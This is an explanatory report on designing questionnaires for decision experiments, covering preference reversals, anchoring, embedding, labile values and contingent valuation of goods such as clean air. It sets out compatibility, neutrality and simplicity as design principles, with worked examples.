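# Designing questionnaires for decision experiments: compatibility, neutrality and simplicity

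## How a questionnaire can shape the answers it records

In decision experiments, researchers ask people to choose between options, to price or rate them, or to judge how likely something is, usually through a questionnaire. Psychologists use the answers to test theories of choice, economists use them to put a money value on things that nobody sells, such as a clean river, and engineers use them to build machines that decide as their users would. These uses depend on the answers reflecting what respondents want or believe. If the answers mainly reflect the questionnaire's layout, the theories, money values and machines will be wrong in ways that are hard to notice afterwards.

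In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe a preference that changes with the question. People give higher prices to consumer goods than to cleaner air when they price each item singly, but they take the cleaner air when they have to choose between the two. The paper discusses this in the context of contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state what they would pay for something that has no market price. Economists have used the method to value wetlands, groundwater, water quality and forest wildlife. It also mattered in United States law, because the Department of the Interior had to write rules for assessing damage to natural resources, and a court ruling had made a substantial redrafting of those rules likely. Officials could reach opposite conclusions about which good people care about more, depending on whether they read only the prices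 or only the choices, and they would have no reason to suspect a badly run survey.

### Elicitation and the two invariance requirements

*Elicitation* means getting a person to state a preference or a belief in a form that others can record and use. The *instrument* is the whole questionnaire: instructions, questions, response scales, layout and order. On a computer, the instrument is the user interface. The *response mode* is the form of the answer, such as a choice, a price, a rating or a probability. In the clean-air case, the response mode changed while the goods stayed the same.

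The most a person would pay for each of two goods should normally rank them in the same order as a direct choice between them. Suppose a woman would pay at most $40 for a camera and at most $30 for a given improvement in air quality (the figures are invented). Buying the camera for $40 would leave her exactly as well off as before, while paying $40 for the cleaner air would leave her worse off, so at that price she does better with the camera. If both were free, she should still choose the camera, unless a $40 difference in her wealth changes her tastes. If she chooses the cleaner air instead, no single ranking of the two fits both of her answers.

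*Procedure invariance* is the requirement that she does not do this: equivalent ways of asking must yield the same preference order. Write x ≻ₘ y for "x ranks above y when the researcher uses method m". Procedure invariance holds if, for any two equivalent methods m and n,

x ≻ₘ y if and only if x ≻ₙ y.

*Description invariance* similarly requires that equivalent descriptions of the options yield the same preference order. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 of 100 die. Both statements give the same facts, so a patient who prefers surgery to tablets after hearing one should also prefer it after hearing the other. A change in answers caused only by a different description of the same facts is a *framing effect*.

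Most physical measurement satisfies something like procedure invariance. For example, two sound balances agree on which of two stones is heavier. But many studies show that preferences often fail both requirements, and Slovic, in *The construction of preference*, stresses that the failures are systematic. If people were just careless, some would price the camera higher and choose the air, about as many would do the reverse, and the errors would roughly cancel across a large group. In the clean-air case the discrepancy runs in one direction, with prices favouring the consumer goods and choices favouring the air, so a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the disagreement between the two methods.

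### The assumption that careful questions read off existing values

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein took up this problem in a 1980 chapter, reprinted as *Knowing What You Want* (1988). The chapter begins with what it calls an "article of faith" among researchers, that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about how desirable various events are. People may not hold these opinions as numbers, or even as words, but careful questioning can turn the feeling into a judgment that a scientist can use. On this view, an elicitation procedure is neutral because it directs the respondent's attention to the issue that interests the investigator and adds nothing else.

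*Measuring Labile Values*, which makes the same argument as the chapter, divides decision making into working out what one wants and then finding the best way to get it. If people have already finished the first step, the elicitor still has to record the result carefully, as when reading a thermometer, but can use whatever response mode is most convenient. An economist who has to add up benefits and costs will ask for dollars, and a psychologist with a statistics package will ask for ratings on a scale.

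When people do not know what they want, or find it hard to work out, small changes in a question can change their answers. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein called such loosely formed preferences *labile values*. Not all values are labile, since someone who has bought coffee every morning for ten years has a fair idea of what a cup is worth to them. But surveys often ask about complex and unfamiliar issues, where the elicitation procedure may become a major force in shaping the values that people express.

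In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) start from the point that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation. People have to build specific preferences out of more basic values, and they look for cues as they do so. Suppose a survey asks a man to state the most he would pay each year for cleaner air. He cares about his children's lungs, dislikes waste and thinks that polluters should pay, but none of these values gives him a dollar figure. He therefore looks for cues in the questionnaire, such as an amount in the previous question, the top of the payment scale, or the words "tax" or "contribution". Fischhoff and colleagues note that the world supplying the cues may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. Advertisers and politicians work with the same factors as researchers, but with different aims.

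Some researchers accept that the answers are inconsistent but do not attribute this to changes in people's underlying values. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* (1989) argues that anomalies can come from the way people translate an inner experience onto different response scales, and offers a model that connects underlying preferences for gambles with choices, minimum selling prices and ratings. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues studied people who stated their preferences among apartments both by choosing and by rating attractiveness. The attribute that people judged more important had a greater effect on choices than on ratings, so the two methods produced different preference orders. A model in which people changed their strategies or weights between tasks, while the values of the apartments stayed constant,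 could account for many features of the data.

This reply shows that an unstable answer does not prove an unstable value, but it helps designers less than it may seem to. Recovering the constant values requires the right model of how people respond in each task, and a researcher with only one price per respondent cannot tell which model is right. Whether or not stable values underlie the answers, the response mode affects what the researcher records.

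### Three errors that an elicitor can induce

*Knowing What You Want* describes three kinds of error that a procedure can produce in people with unsettled views: random error, systematic error and unduly extreme judgments. These errors have different causes, and a remedy for one may not reduce another.

Questions that confuse respondents produce random error. Suppose that 70% of residents want a park extended, and a questionnaire asks, "Do you oppose the plan not to extend the park?" If one in five people on each side misreads the negatives and gives the wrong answer, the share of recorded answers in favour is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The wording favours neither answer, but recorded support is eight points too low because more supporters than opponents misread the question. When respondents state amounts of money, errors upwards and downwards can cancel out in the average, but random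 errors in yes-or-no answers pull the result towards an even split, and interviewing more people does not correct this.

Hinting at the "correct" response causes systematic error. A survey might first ask whether a household would pay $100 a year for cleaner air, and then ask for the most it would pay. A respondent with no figure in mind can reasonably take the $100 as a sign of what such things cost, or of what a decent person offers. Had the survey started at $10, the same respondent might have given a much lower figure. Psychologists call this tendency to rely heavily on an initial piece of information *anchoring*. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) examined it in the elicitation of value functions, the curves decision analysts use to convert an attribute such as cost or distance into a score. They point out that elicitation methods still assume, as they did in 1980, that preferences are coherent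 and stable.

Judgments come out too extreme when the procedure suggests that respondents have clearer and more coherent opinions than they do. For example, a question about a proposed nature reserve might allow only "for" and "against". A woman who first heard of the reserve a minute ago and leans very slightly towards it ticks "for", and her neighbour, who has campaigned for it for years, gives the same answer. She answered sincerely and without any hint from the question, but the data don't show how weak her preference is, so the public looks more decided than it is. Asking for an exact dollar amount can do similar damage, because "$85" looks considered even if it was a guess.

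According to the chapter, acting on such answers may lead to decisions that are not in the decision maker's best interest. It may encourage action where caution would be better, or the reverse. A precise number also hides how poorly formulated the respondent's views are, so the analyst has no reason to return and give them the time and careful development they need.

### Four ways to influence a respondent

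Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also listed the ways an elicitor can affect what a respondent says: defining the issue, controlling the respondent's perspective, changing the respondent's confidence, and changing the respondent. The list runs roughly from influences that act before the interview begins to those that last after it ends. A survey on air quality can illustrate all four.

*Defining the issue* happens at the drafting stage, when the elicitor decides that there is a problem worth asking about, which options and consequences belong to it, what to call them and in which unit people should answer. An elicitor who describes the effect of smog on asthma but leaves out the effect of new rules on jobs at the local steelworks has already partly determined the answers. Gregory and colleagues list the omission of important information among the published complaints against contingent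 valuation questionnaires. Respondents can hardly correct for such omissions, since people seldom notice what a form has left out.

The elicitor can control the perspective from which people view the facts without changing the facts. Ten questions about children's health, placed before the question about payment, invite people to answer as parents, while ten about household bills invite them to answer as taxpayers. Most adults really do have both perspectives, so respondents will not feel that anyone has imposed a view on them. Timing has a similar effect, because the same people will be in a different frame of mind during a week of heavy smog than during a clear, windy month.

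*Changing confidence* means altering how firmly people hold the view they have just expressed. If an interviewer takes a hesitant respondent through a dozen trade-offs, ignores two contradictions and reads back a tidy summary, the respondent may think they had a clear position all along, when much of it came from the interviewer. An interviewer who dwells on every contradiction can instead make a sensible view seem confused. This influence is hard to detect in the answers because the direction of the preference need not change.

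Lastly, the elicitor may *change the respondent*. People who answer questions about a wetland for an hour learn what a wetland does, and some will form new opinions. They may also abandon old ones if the questions persuade them that their earlier view was naive. Not all of this is contamination. *Measuring Labile Values* recommends a version of it, and suggests that there may be no substitute for an interactive procedure in which the elicitor admits to helping create the values as well as recording them. The elicitor might give respondents analytical tools that deepen their view of the problem and help them judge in their own interest. Even a very careful procedure may fail to resolve a basic inconsistency in what somebody wants. It may then be necessary to admit this and act accordingly, for instance by preferring a small, reversible step.

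Any question defines an issue and any scale offers cues, so a designer cannot avoid influencing the answers. The practical task is to know which influences are present and to choose among them. Fischhoff and colleagues provide a second way of sorting these influences, by the four elements of any behaviour: the organism (here the respondent, who may be tired), the stimulus that the respondent has to evaluate (such as a vague description of the air-quality plan), the response mode (such as a request for dollars instead of a choice), and the surrounding context (such as a noisy room). They also cite the psychologist William McGuire's observation that researchers first treat such factors as nuisances to control, and later find them important enough to study in their own right.

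### Three principles for the designer

In *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory*, Jiang and Wang (2018) state three rules, called compatibility, neutrality and simplicity. They used these rules to design a computer survey about whether a robot or a person should do a job.

Jiang and Wang credit the three principles to the 1988 chapter. The chapter's published summary contains the older assumption, the challenge to it and the three errors, but does not list any principles. It is safest to treat the principles as Jiang and Wang's own summary of the design advice they drew from the chapter. The chapter diagnoses the problem and gives good reasons to want rules of this kind, but Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein might not have chosen these three or thought them sufficient.

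*Compatibility* means that the question has the same form as the real decision it is meant to inform. Jiang and Wang describe this as the question's "real-world appearance". In the clean-air case, a designer can use this rule to choose between two conflicting results. If citizens will vote for one of two projects, the survey should have them choose. If a court needs a sum in damages, there is a case for asking about money, although the clean-air result is a reason to be wary of the sum. Following the rule makes it more likely that the response mode will affect people in the same way in the survey and in the real decision, but it does not establish that the choice or the price is the true preference.

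Compatibility has another meaning in this literature. *Compatibility Effects* proposes that an attribute of an option gains weight when it is compatible with the response. For example, when people answer in dollars, they may pay more attention to whatever the description gives in dollars. This report uses *scale compatibility* for this tendency in respondents, which is often a source of bias, and *compatibility* alone for something a designer tries to achieve.

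*Neutrality* means that the questionnaire does not push respondents toward one answer or one kind of information. Jiang and Wang describe this as avoiding implicit biases in how the survey presents information. Bias toward one kind of information is harder to avoid. Designers are more likely to notice a question that praises one of the options than a page that charts the probabilities but gives the costs as plain figures. Such a page may well lead people to give the probabilities more weight.

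*Simplicity* means that the instrument demands no more mental work than the question needs. In Jiang and Wang's version, the designer should reduce the workload "without destroying subjects' intuition". This qualification limits the rule, since a designer could otherwise make any decision easy by removing most of what there is to decide.

Simplicity reduces random error, because people who can follow a question make fewer slips. Neutrality reduces systematic error, because it removes hints about how to answer. Compatibility instead ties the answer to a particular use. None of the three principles deals directly with unduly extreme judgments. A short, balanced and realistic question can still draw a firm answer from someone with no firm view, and may do so more readily than a clumsy one because it gives the respondent no reason to hesitate.

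The principles can also conflict. Jiang and Wang wanted to show the differences between two options on the screen, which follows the simplicity principle by sparing respondents the arithmetic. But seeing the differences can prime people to think the way the theory under study predicts, which goes against neutrality.

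## Deciding what to ask and whether people have an answer

A designer first has to decide what to ask and whether respondents are likely to have an answer. Fischhoff (2005), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, divides any evaluation into four parts. Someone specifies the question, and the respondent understands its terms, derives a value for that question from more general values, and expresses the value in a public form. An answer can go wrong at any of these steps, and a response of "$20" doesn't show which one.

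### Cleaner air in four steps

Suppose a city council is thinking of making a power station cut its smoke, and the council's survey asks, "How much would you pay each year for cleaner air?"

*Specifying* this question properly takes many more words. The council has not said how much cleaner the air would be, when the change would come, whether people would pay through taxes or electricity bills, or whether their neighbours would pay too. Gregory and colleagues cite a scheme by Fischhoff and Lita Furby that sorts such details into the good, the payment and the social context. *The Social Context of Contingent Valuation Transactions* (Welch and Fischhoff, 2001) reports two studies about a proposed clean-up of the Monongahela River, in which participants judged features of the social context to be as relevant as features of the good and the payment.

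A badly specified question may also ask people for money they do not think they owe. In an air-quality study that Gregory and colleagues cite, 35% of respondents refused to state a payment or answered zero, although they reported on other scales that they valued the improvement strongly. Someone who thinks that clean air is theirs by right, or that the polluter should pay, has good reason to answer zero. Those zeros help a council predict the vote on a planned tax, but they would mislead a court deciding what a power station owes, because householders' refusal to pay does not reduce the damage. A survey for the court should instead ask how valuable the air is.

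Respondents may *understand the terms* differently from the researcher. The same study found roughly equal payments for the health benefits of cleaner air, for better visibility, and for all the improvements together. Respondents apparently assumed that air clean enough to improve health would also be clearer, though the researchers had not said so. If each payment were $40 (an invented figure), an analyst who added the payments for health and visibility would report $80 for improvements that people valued at $40.

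Clear descriptions help respondents answer. For a survey on river quality, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave 2,000 households maps of current and improved conditions, and described the steps between quality levels in words and pictures, with icons for swimming, wading, fishing and boating. They then asked about extra taxes of $20 to $750 a year. A household can picture a river fit for wading but not for swimming more easily than a concentration of phosphorus. But Gregory and colleagues argue that giving every respondent full information, as Fischhoff and Furby wanted, is impractical because most people are neither experts in technical matters nor good at learning them. They would leave the technical facts to experts and ask the public only about values.

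A resident who understands the plan still has to work out a value, usually from several basic values that she has never weighed against each other. People in this position tend to simplify. According to the research that Gregory and colleagues review, they use fewer pieces of information than they say they do, usually without realizing it. In *Eliciting Environmental Values A Constructivist Approach*, a progress report to the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Fischhoff (1997) found that people understand in general that money given to one environmental cause is not available for another, but have difficulty applying this in specific cases. The resident might offer $100 for the air without thinking of the river, the forest and the other causes she would also support.

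Finally, she has to *express* the value, and people can feel strongly about something without having a dollar value for it in mind. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed this in a 1979 study that Gregory and colleagues describe. Respondents compared how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society with a standard loss, and stated how many times greater or smaller it was. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If people had dollar values in mind, the second group's multipliers should have been 100 times as large, but they were almost identical. The average multiplier for a death caused by alcohol was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, which implies losses of $910,000 and $8,900. Across the 34 causes, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.94, so the groups agreed closely on which deaths were worse, but the dollar amounts depended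 almost entirely on the standard the researchers chose.

### When respondents answer another question

Respondents seldom say that they have misunderstood a question. *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* (Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, 1999) examines how people interpret the tasks that researchers set them. People add whatever they need to make a sparse question real enough to answer, and they ignore parts of a rich, realistic one to make it manageable. A longer description may therefore replace one kind of misreading with the other, so the designer has to find out what people added or dropped.

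Mistrust distorts answers in the same way as misunderstanding. Suppose a man would pay $100 a year for cleaner air but thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the council will deliver it. He may sensibly write $25, because he is valuing a doubtful promise. An analyst who takes $25 as the value he places on cleaner air will underestimate it by a factor of four, and no adjustment to the payment scale will correct the error.

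If respondents misread a question, according to Fischhoff and colleagues, the researcher can revise it until people answer it as intended, or find out which question they answered and interpret the data accordingly. Revising is usually better when there is time, and interviews during testing are a good way to find misreadings. Researchers can reinterpret data they have already collected, but only if the questionnaire asked respondents what they thought they were valuing.

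### Valuing a part as highly as the whole

*Embedding* is the tendency to value part of something about as highly as the whole. In the best-known case, which Gregory and colleagues recount, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked Toronto residents what they would pay to maintain fishing by cleaning up lakes. The residents said they would pay almost as much for the lakes in one small area of Ontario as for all the lakes in the province. Adding up such answers area by area would give a total many times larger than the amount residents gave for the whole province.

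Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying moral satisfaction, which a small good cause supplies about as well as a large one. Gregory and colleagues suggest that respondents had no monetary value for the lakes. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, offer a third explanation, that people judge a set of things by their feeling about a typical member and neglect how many members the set has. On this account, a respondent pictures one polluted lake, reacts to it, and turns the reaction into a dollar amount, which therefore differs little between ten lakes and ten thousand.

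In *Embedding Effects*, Fischhoff and eight colleagues (1993) tested whether embedding might be due to faults in the method, such as people having difficulty using dollars or failing to take in the details of the scenario. They compared direct dollar estimates with a simpler response mode, in which people compared goods in pairs. Embedding was considerable in both modes but much weaker in the paired comparisons, and the preferences people expressed in the two modes were usually inconsistent. The researchers also asked participants to describe the scenario they had just heard, and many got key details wrong. Embedding decreased when the researchers reanalysed the answers according to the question each person reported having answered.

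In an invented example of this reanalysis, one group hears about the lakes in a single district and another about all the lakes in the province, and both offer an average of $50. The equal averages look like complete embedding, but they could also arise if half of each group had the wrong lakes in mind, with everyone thinking of the district offering $30 and everyone thinking of the province offering $70. Regrouping people by the lakes they had in mind would then show that they would pay more than twice as much for the province. The method depends on honest and accurate recall. Someone who has just offered a large sum may remember the good as larger than it was, which would make the answers look more sensitive to size than they were.

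Some embedding remained even when comparisons were easy, so better wording and an easier response mode should reduce the problem but probably will not remove it. For the cleaner-air survey, a simple precaution is to ask one random group about a small reduction in smoke and another about a large one. If both groups offer the same amount, the council should not use that figure to decide how large the reduction should be.

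### Do people already have the values?

How much a designer can achieve depends on what preferences respondents already have. In the traditional economic view, as *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) describes it, consumers have well-developed preferences over the attributes of products and choose whatever offers the best trade-off. Many practitioners of contingent valuation take a similar view of public goods and blame odd results on poor technique, and they have some evidence for this. Gregory and colleagues, who criticize the usual method, acknowledge that its results roughly match market prices in experiments with goods that have a market. They also report that different ways of valuing the same environmental resource agree to within about 50%.

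People's rankings of public issues are also fairly stable across response scales. In a study reported by Kahneman and colleagues, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum evaluated up to 19 of 37 public issues, such as a threat to the peregrine falcon. Each visitor used only one of four scales: willingness to pay, political support, importance or expected satisfaction from contributing. The ranking of the issues by average payment correlated at between 0.76 and 0.84 with the rankings from the other three scales, where 1 would mean an identical order. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the rankings reflect an attitude, a degree of liking or disliking, which respondents can express in dollars as easily as on a rating scale. Such an attitude may be enough to rank the issues, but it does not determine how much any one of them is worth.

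In a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, Fischhoff considered the possibility that people hold only basic values and derive the rest, which would make many of their specific preferences easy to change. The best argument for this view is that there are so many possible questions that nobody has thought through more than a few of them. Gregory and colleagues describe a range of goods from groceries, which people buy every week, through appliances, cars and houses, to wilderness and air quality, which they never buy. The further along this range a good is, the weaker the link between caring about it and having a price for it.

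The economist Charles Plott proposed that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback. If he is right, a first answer in an unfamiliar task is poor evidence of what someone wants, and odd choices should become rarer as people repeat the task, experience the consequences and have money at stake. Market experiments in which preference reversals fade with repetition give some support to this idea. It also explains why people can shop consistently but answer surveys erratically.

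These views predict different effects from an irrelevant number placed before a question. If people already have a price in mind, the number should have little effect. If they discover their preferences, it should affect early answers and then lose its influence. If they construct an answer and then try to be consistent with it, the influence could last.

### Prices that are arbitrary at first and orderly afterwards

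In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to take care. Students with numbers above the median stated values 57% to 107% higher than those with numbers below it, depending on the product. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they knew which they preferred even though their prices depended heavily on an identification number.

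One might object that the students had never used that keyboard, so for the next experiment the researchers chose an experience they could supply in full beforehand, an unpleasant high-pitched sound played through headphones. After 132 participants had heard 30 seconds of it, one group considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another considered 50 cents, and a third saw no figure. Over nine trials, all participants stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. A computer then drew a random price. If it was higher than the participant's own, the participant heard the sound and received the computer's price, so participants did best by stating their true minimum.

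The group that had started with 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents, compared with 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 44 cents in the group without a figure. Everyone's prices still rose sensibly with duration, averaging 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. A researcher who saw only one group's data could easily take this pattern as evidence of stable underlying values.

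These results fit poorly with the view that people discover their preferences. Prices fell somewhat after the first three trials, but the gap between the groups did not close. The gap also persisted in an auction experiment, in which 53 students considered a payment of either 10 cents or $1 and then bid against each other in groups of six to eight. For the one-minute sound, the average bid was 67 cents in the groups that had considered 10 cents and $2.11 in those that had considered $1. Bids became more alike within each group, but they settled around an arbitrary level for each group, because participants had learned from others who had all seen the same figure.

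In another experiment, 44 students heard three different sounds, each with its own suggested payment. Some saw the amounts in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents, and others in reverse. By the third sound everyone had seen all three figures, but those who started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, while those who started at 10 cents asked for 45. The first figure therefore influenced answers more than the most recent one, even though it had come with a different sound. Ariely and colleagues conclude that arbitrary influences can sway a first decision, and that later answers then follow it as a precedent.

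A defender of Plott could reply that a 25-minute session gives people little time to learn, and that those who ask for too much money learn less because they hear the sound less often. In the nine-trial experiment, the high-starting group heard the sound an average of 2.8 times and the low-starting group 4.5 times. This is a fair reason for caution in generalising to a lifetime of shopping, but most questionnaires offer far less practice than this experiment did.

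In a version with longer sounds and higher payments, 90 students also ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. Students with high social security numbers had asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55, but the two groups ranked the sound about the same. This suggests that the students mainly had trouble turning a feeling into money, as in the study of 34 causes of death. In other cases, people may lack the feeling itself. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* reports three studies in which people who had sampled an experience sometimes had no settled sense of whether it was good or bad.

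### Recording, practising or building an answer

A quick answer is good enough when people have dealt with the same question many times. It may also be enough when the researcher needs only a rough ranking of unfamiliar issues. Long explanations would then take effort to read and give respondents cues they don't need.

Practice rounds are useful when people are familiar with the content of a task but not its format. They let people learn, for instance, that understating their price can cost them money. But a dollar figure in a practice round can set a precedent that shapes later answers, and showing respondents what others said can spread it. A designer who needs practice rounds should keep relevant amounts out of them where possible, or vary the amounts at random and check whether they affect the main answers. Consistent answers after practice do not show that the practice revealed an existing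 preference, since the prices for the sounds were consistent too.

For complex and unfamiliar goods, Gregory and colleagues recommend helping respondents to build an answer. They compare the designer to an architect who constructs a defensible expression of value, and reject the picture of an archaeologist who uncovers one. Their method comes from multiattribute utility theory, which treats the value of an option as a combination of its values on separate attributes. It has four steps:

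1. Analysts ask small groups of affected people which aspects of the problem matter to them, and ask experts for the facts.
2. The groups score the possible outcomes on each attribute, say from 0 to 100, and judge how important the attributes are relative to each other.
3. The analyst combines the scores into a total and converts it into dollars.
4. The analyst varies the scores and weights to see which of them affect the total most.

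In the simplest case the total is a weighted sum,

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is the plan's score on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute.

Suppose residents care about three effects of cleaner air: better health, less soot on buildings and a clearer view (all figures are invented). They judge a move from 0 to 100 on health to be twice as good as the same move on soot, and the move on soot to be four times as good as the one on the view. The analyst then checks whether they also judge the move on health to be eight times as good as the one on the view. If they do, the weights are 8, 4 and 1. A plan that scores 50 on health, 50 on soot and 100 on the view gets 8 × 50 + 4 × 50 + 1 × 100 = 700 points. If removing all the soot, which scores 4 × 100 = 400 points, would save the city $2 million a year in cleaning, each point is worth $5,000 a year and the whole plan is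 worth $3.5 million a year.

Nobody had to think of a price for clean air as a whole, and anyone who disputes the result can see which judgment to challenge. The result depends heavily on the conversion into dollars. If the true cleaning bill is $1 million, the plan's value falls by half, so Gregory and colleagues advise finding several points at which to convert. Adding the scores also assumes that the worth of one attribute does not depend on the level of another. The method uses intensive work with fewer than a hundred people instead of a survey of hundreds or thousands. When Gregory and colleagues proposed it in 1992, they knew of no contingent valuation study that had used it.

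Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can do this kind of work. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two forums in which members of the West German public considered long-term energy policy. The values they stated informally conflicted substantially with those from the formal models, but the participants felt comfortable with the procedure and resolved the conflicts. Fischhoff tried a related approach on a proposed energy tax and a river clean-up. Citizens took an active part and asked sensible questions about the extra analyses he offered, but the results were mixed on whether their answers changed when they should and not otherwise.

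### Is helping a way of steering?

An analyst who helps people form their values may end up forming the values for them. The list of attributes affects what people pay attention to, and they may trust a total more than they should because it was calculated. When participants in the German forums made their intuitions and the models agree, they may have been thinking more clearly or deferring to the experts in the room.

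Every questionnaire has some influence on people's answers, so leaving them alone does not solve the problem. The students who priced the keyboard had no analyst to advise them, and an arbitrary number still affected their prices. An open procedure at least leaves a record of what people considered, which a single dollar figure does not, but its designer can still choose a harmful influence. Gregory and colleagues' proposal carries this risk when the groups' totals differ, because they suggest that the analyst return to each group and explore whether small changes in its judgments would bring the totals closer together. A group that hears which change would produce agreement is under some pressure to make it.

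Several precautions make the help easier to defend. The people affected should name the attributes, not the analyst. Participants should be free to reject a total that still seems wrong after they check its parts. Researchers can also vary the help, discussing health first with a random half of the sample and household costs first with the other half. If the results differ widely, they should report the range. Respondents also have an interest in how their answers are used. *Eliciting Environmental Values*, the EPA's final report on Fischhoff's project, lists work on what informed consent to the use of their answers in policy would involve.

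Sometimes, however, the designer should not help respondents think. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, propose a "building code" for such questions and note that it must depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A council designing an air-quality plan around residents' considered values has reason to help them think. If it wants to predict next month's vote on the plan, it needs to know what people will do after reading a leaflet and hearing a few slogans. Spending an afternoon with an analyst would make its respondents less like those voters.

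## Choosing between choices, prices and ratings

Under the compatibility principle, a survey should use the same response mode as the real decision, so that the mode affects answers and decisions in much the same way. A shop deciding which of two phones to stock should therefore ask customers to pick one, while an auctioneer setting a reserve price should ask people what they would bid.

Following this rule can introduce the separate problem of scale compatibility. Asking for prices suits the auctioneer's purpose, but it also leads respondents to give extra weight to anything described in dollars. This does little harm to the auctioneer's forecast, because bidders will do the same at the auction. But a financial adviser who asks clients to price several investments and recommends the one they price highest may recommend one they would turn down in a direct choice.

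Much of the evidence on response modes comes from simple gambles. A gamble has only two kinds of attribute, the chances and the amounts, so researchers can work out which of them drives an answer.

### Two bets worth nine chips each

In 1968 Slovic and Lichtenstein observed that the chances of winning and losing mainly determined how people rated gambles and chose between them, whereas the amounts mainly determined the prices at which people would buy or sell. If so, it should be possible to build a pair of gambles in which the same person chooses one and puts a higher price on the other. Slovic describes several tests of this idea, including one that he and Lichtenstein published in 1973, which they had run on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. A typical pair consisted of a safer bet and a long shot, with chips worth 25 cents each:

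- The safer bet wins 12 chips with probability 11/12 and loses 24 with probability 1/12.
- The long shot wins 79 chips with probability 2/12 and loses 5 with probability 10/12.

The expected value of a bet is its average result over many plays, and here it is the same for both:

safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips

long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = (158 − 50)/12 = 9 chips

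Each player first chose between the bets and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The choices split about evenly, but the long shot got the higher selling price about 88% of the time. Among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot, which is a preference reversal. That is almost the same as the overall rate, so a player's choice barely predicted which bet they would price higher.

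People whose choices conflict with their prices can lose money. Suppose a man prefers the safer bet in a direct choice, but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $8. If his prices measure what the bets are worth to him, he should be willing to buy the long shot for $8, swap it for the safer bet, and sell the safer bet for $4. He is then $4 poorer, holds no bet, and can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people who stuck to their answers kept losing money this way without ever playing a bet.

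### Attempts to remove the effect

Economic theory assumes that people have one ranking of their options. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to defend this assumption with experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen reasons why preference reversals might not matter to economists, including that participants might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study. They added incentives, let people say they were indifferent, checked whether people were inflating their selling prices as a bargaining move, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals persisted.

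To try to eliminate preference reversals, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the payoffs, and Reilly put the money at risk on a desk in front of the participant. Reilly found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott, but neither higher payoffs nor visible money eliminated them. Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether in 1994, eliminated the reversals in market experiments with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

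The market results show that people can learn to make their prices and choices agree when disagreement keeps costing them money, but people usually answer each question in a questionnaire only once and lose no money by being inconsistent. Experience without such losses seems to help less. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let participants watch the lotteries play out before making any decisions. This made the usual kind of reversal less common, but it still occurred more often than the opposite kind.

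### Inconsistent preferences or inflated prices?

A reversal could arise in two ways. People's preferences might be *intransitive*, meaning that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Some economists tried to save the theory of choice by allowing for such preferences. Alternatively, people might rank options consistently when they choose but depart from that ranking when they state prices, which would violate procedure invariance.

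Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities in 1990 by adding a sure amount of money. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $8. The researcher also offers her $6, which lies between her two prices, against each bet in turn. Her two further choices show what went wrong:

| $6 or the long shot? | $6 or the safer bet? | Diagnosis |
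|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $6 | Her choices are intransitive: she takes the safer bet over the long shot, the long shot over $6, and $6 over the safer bet |
| $6 | $6 | She overpriced the long shot, because she said it was worth $8 but prefers $6 |
| Long shot | Safer bet | She underpriced the safer bet, because she said it was worth $4 but prefers it to $6 |
| $6 | Safer bet | She overpriced the long shot and underpriced the safer bet |

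The study used 18 such sets of two bets and a cash amount, and produced the usual reversal rate of 40% to 50%. Only 10% of the reversals came from intransitive choices. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds, and underpricing of the safer bet alone for less than 10%. In an example of the pattern from *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), 71% of participants chose an 8/9 chance of $4 over a 1/9 chance of $40, but 67% put a higher price on the 1/9 chance.

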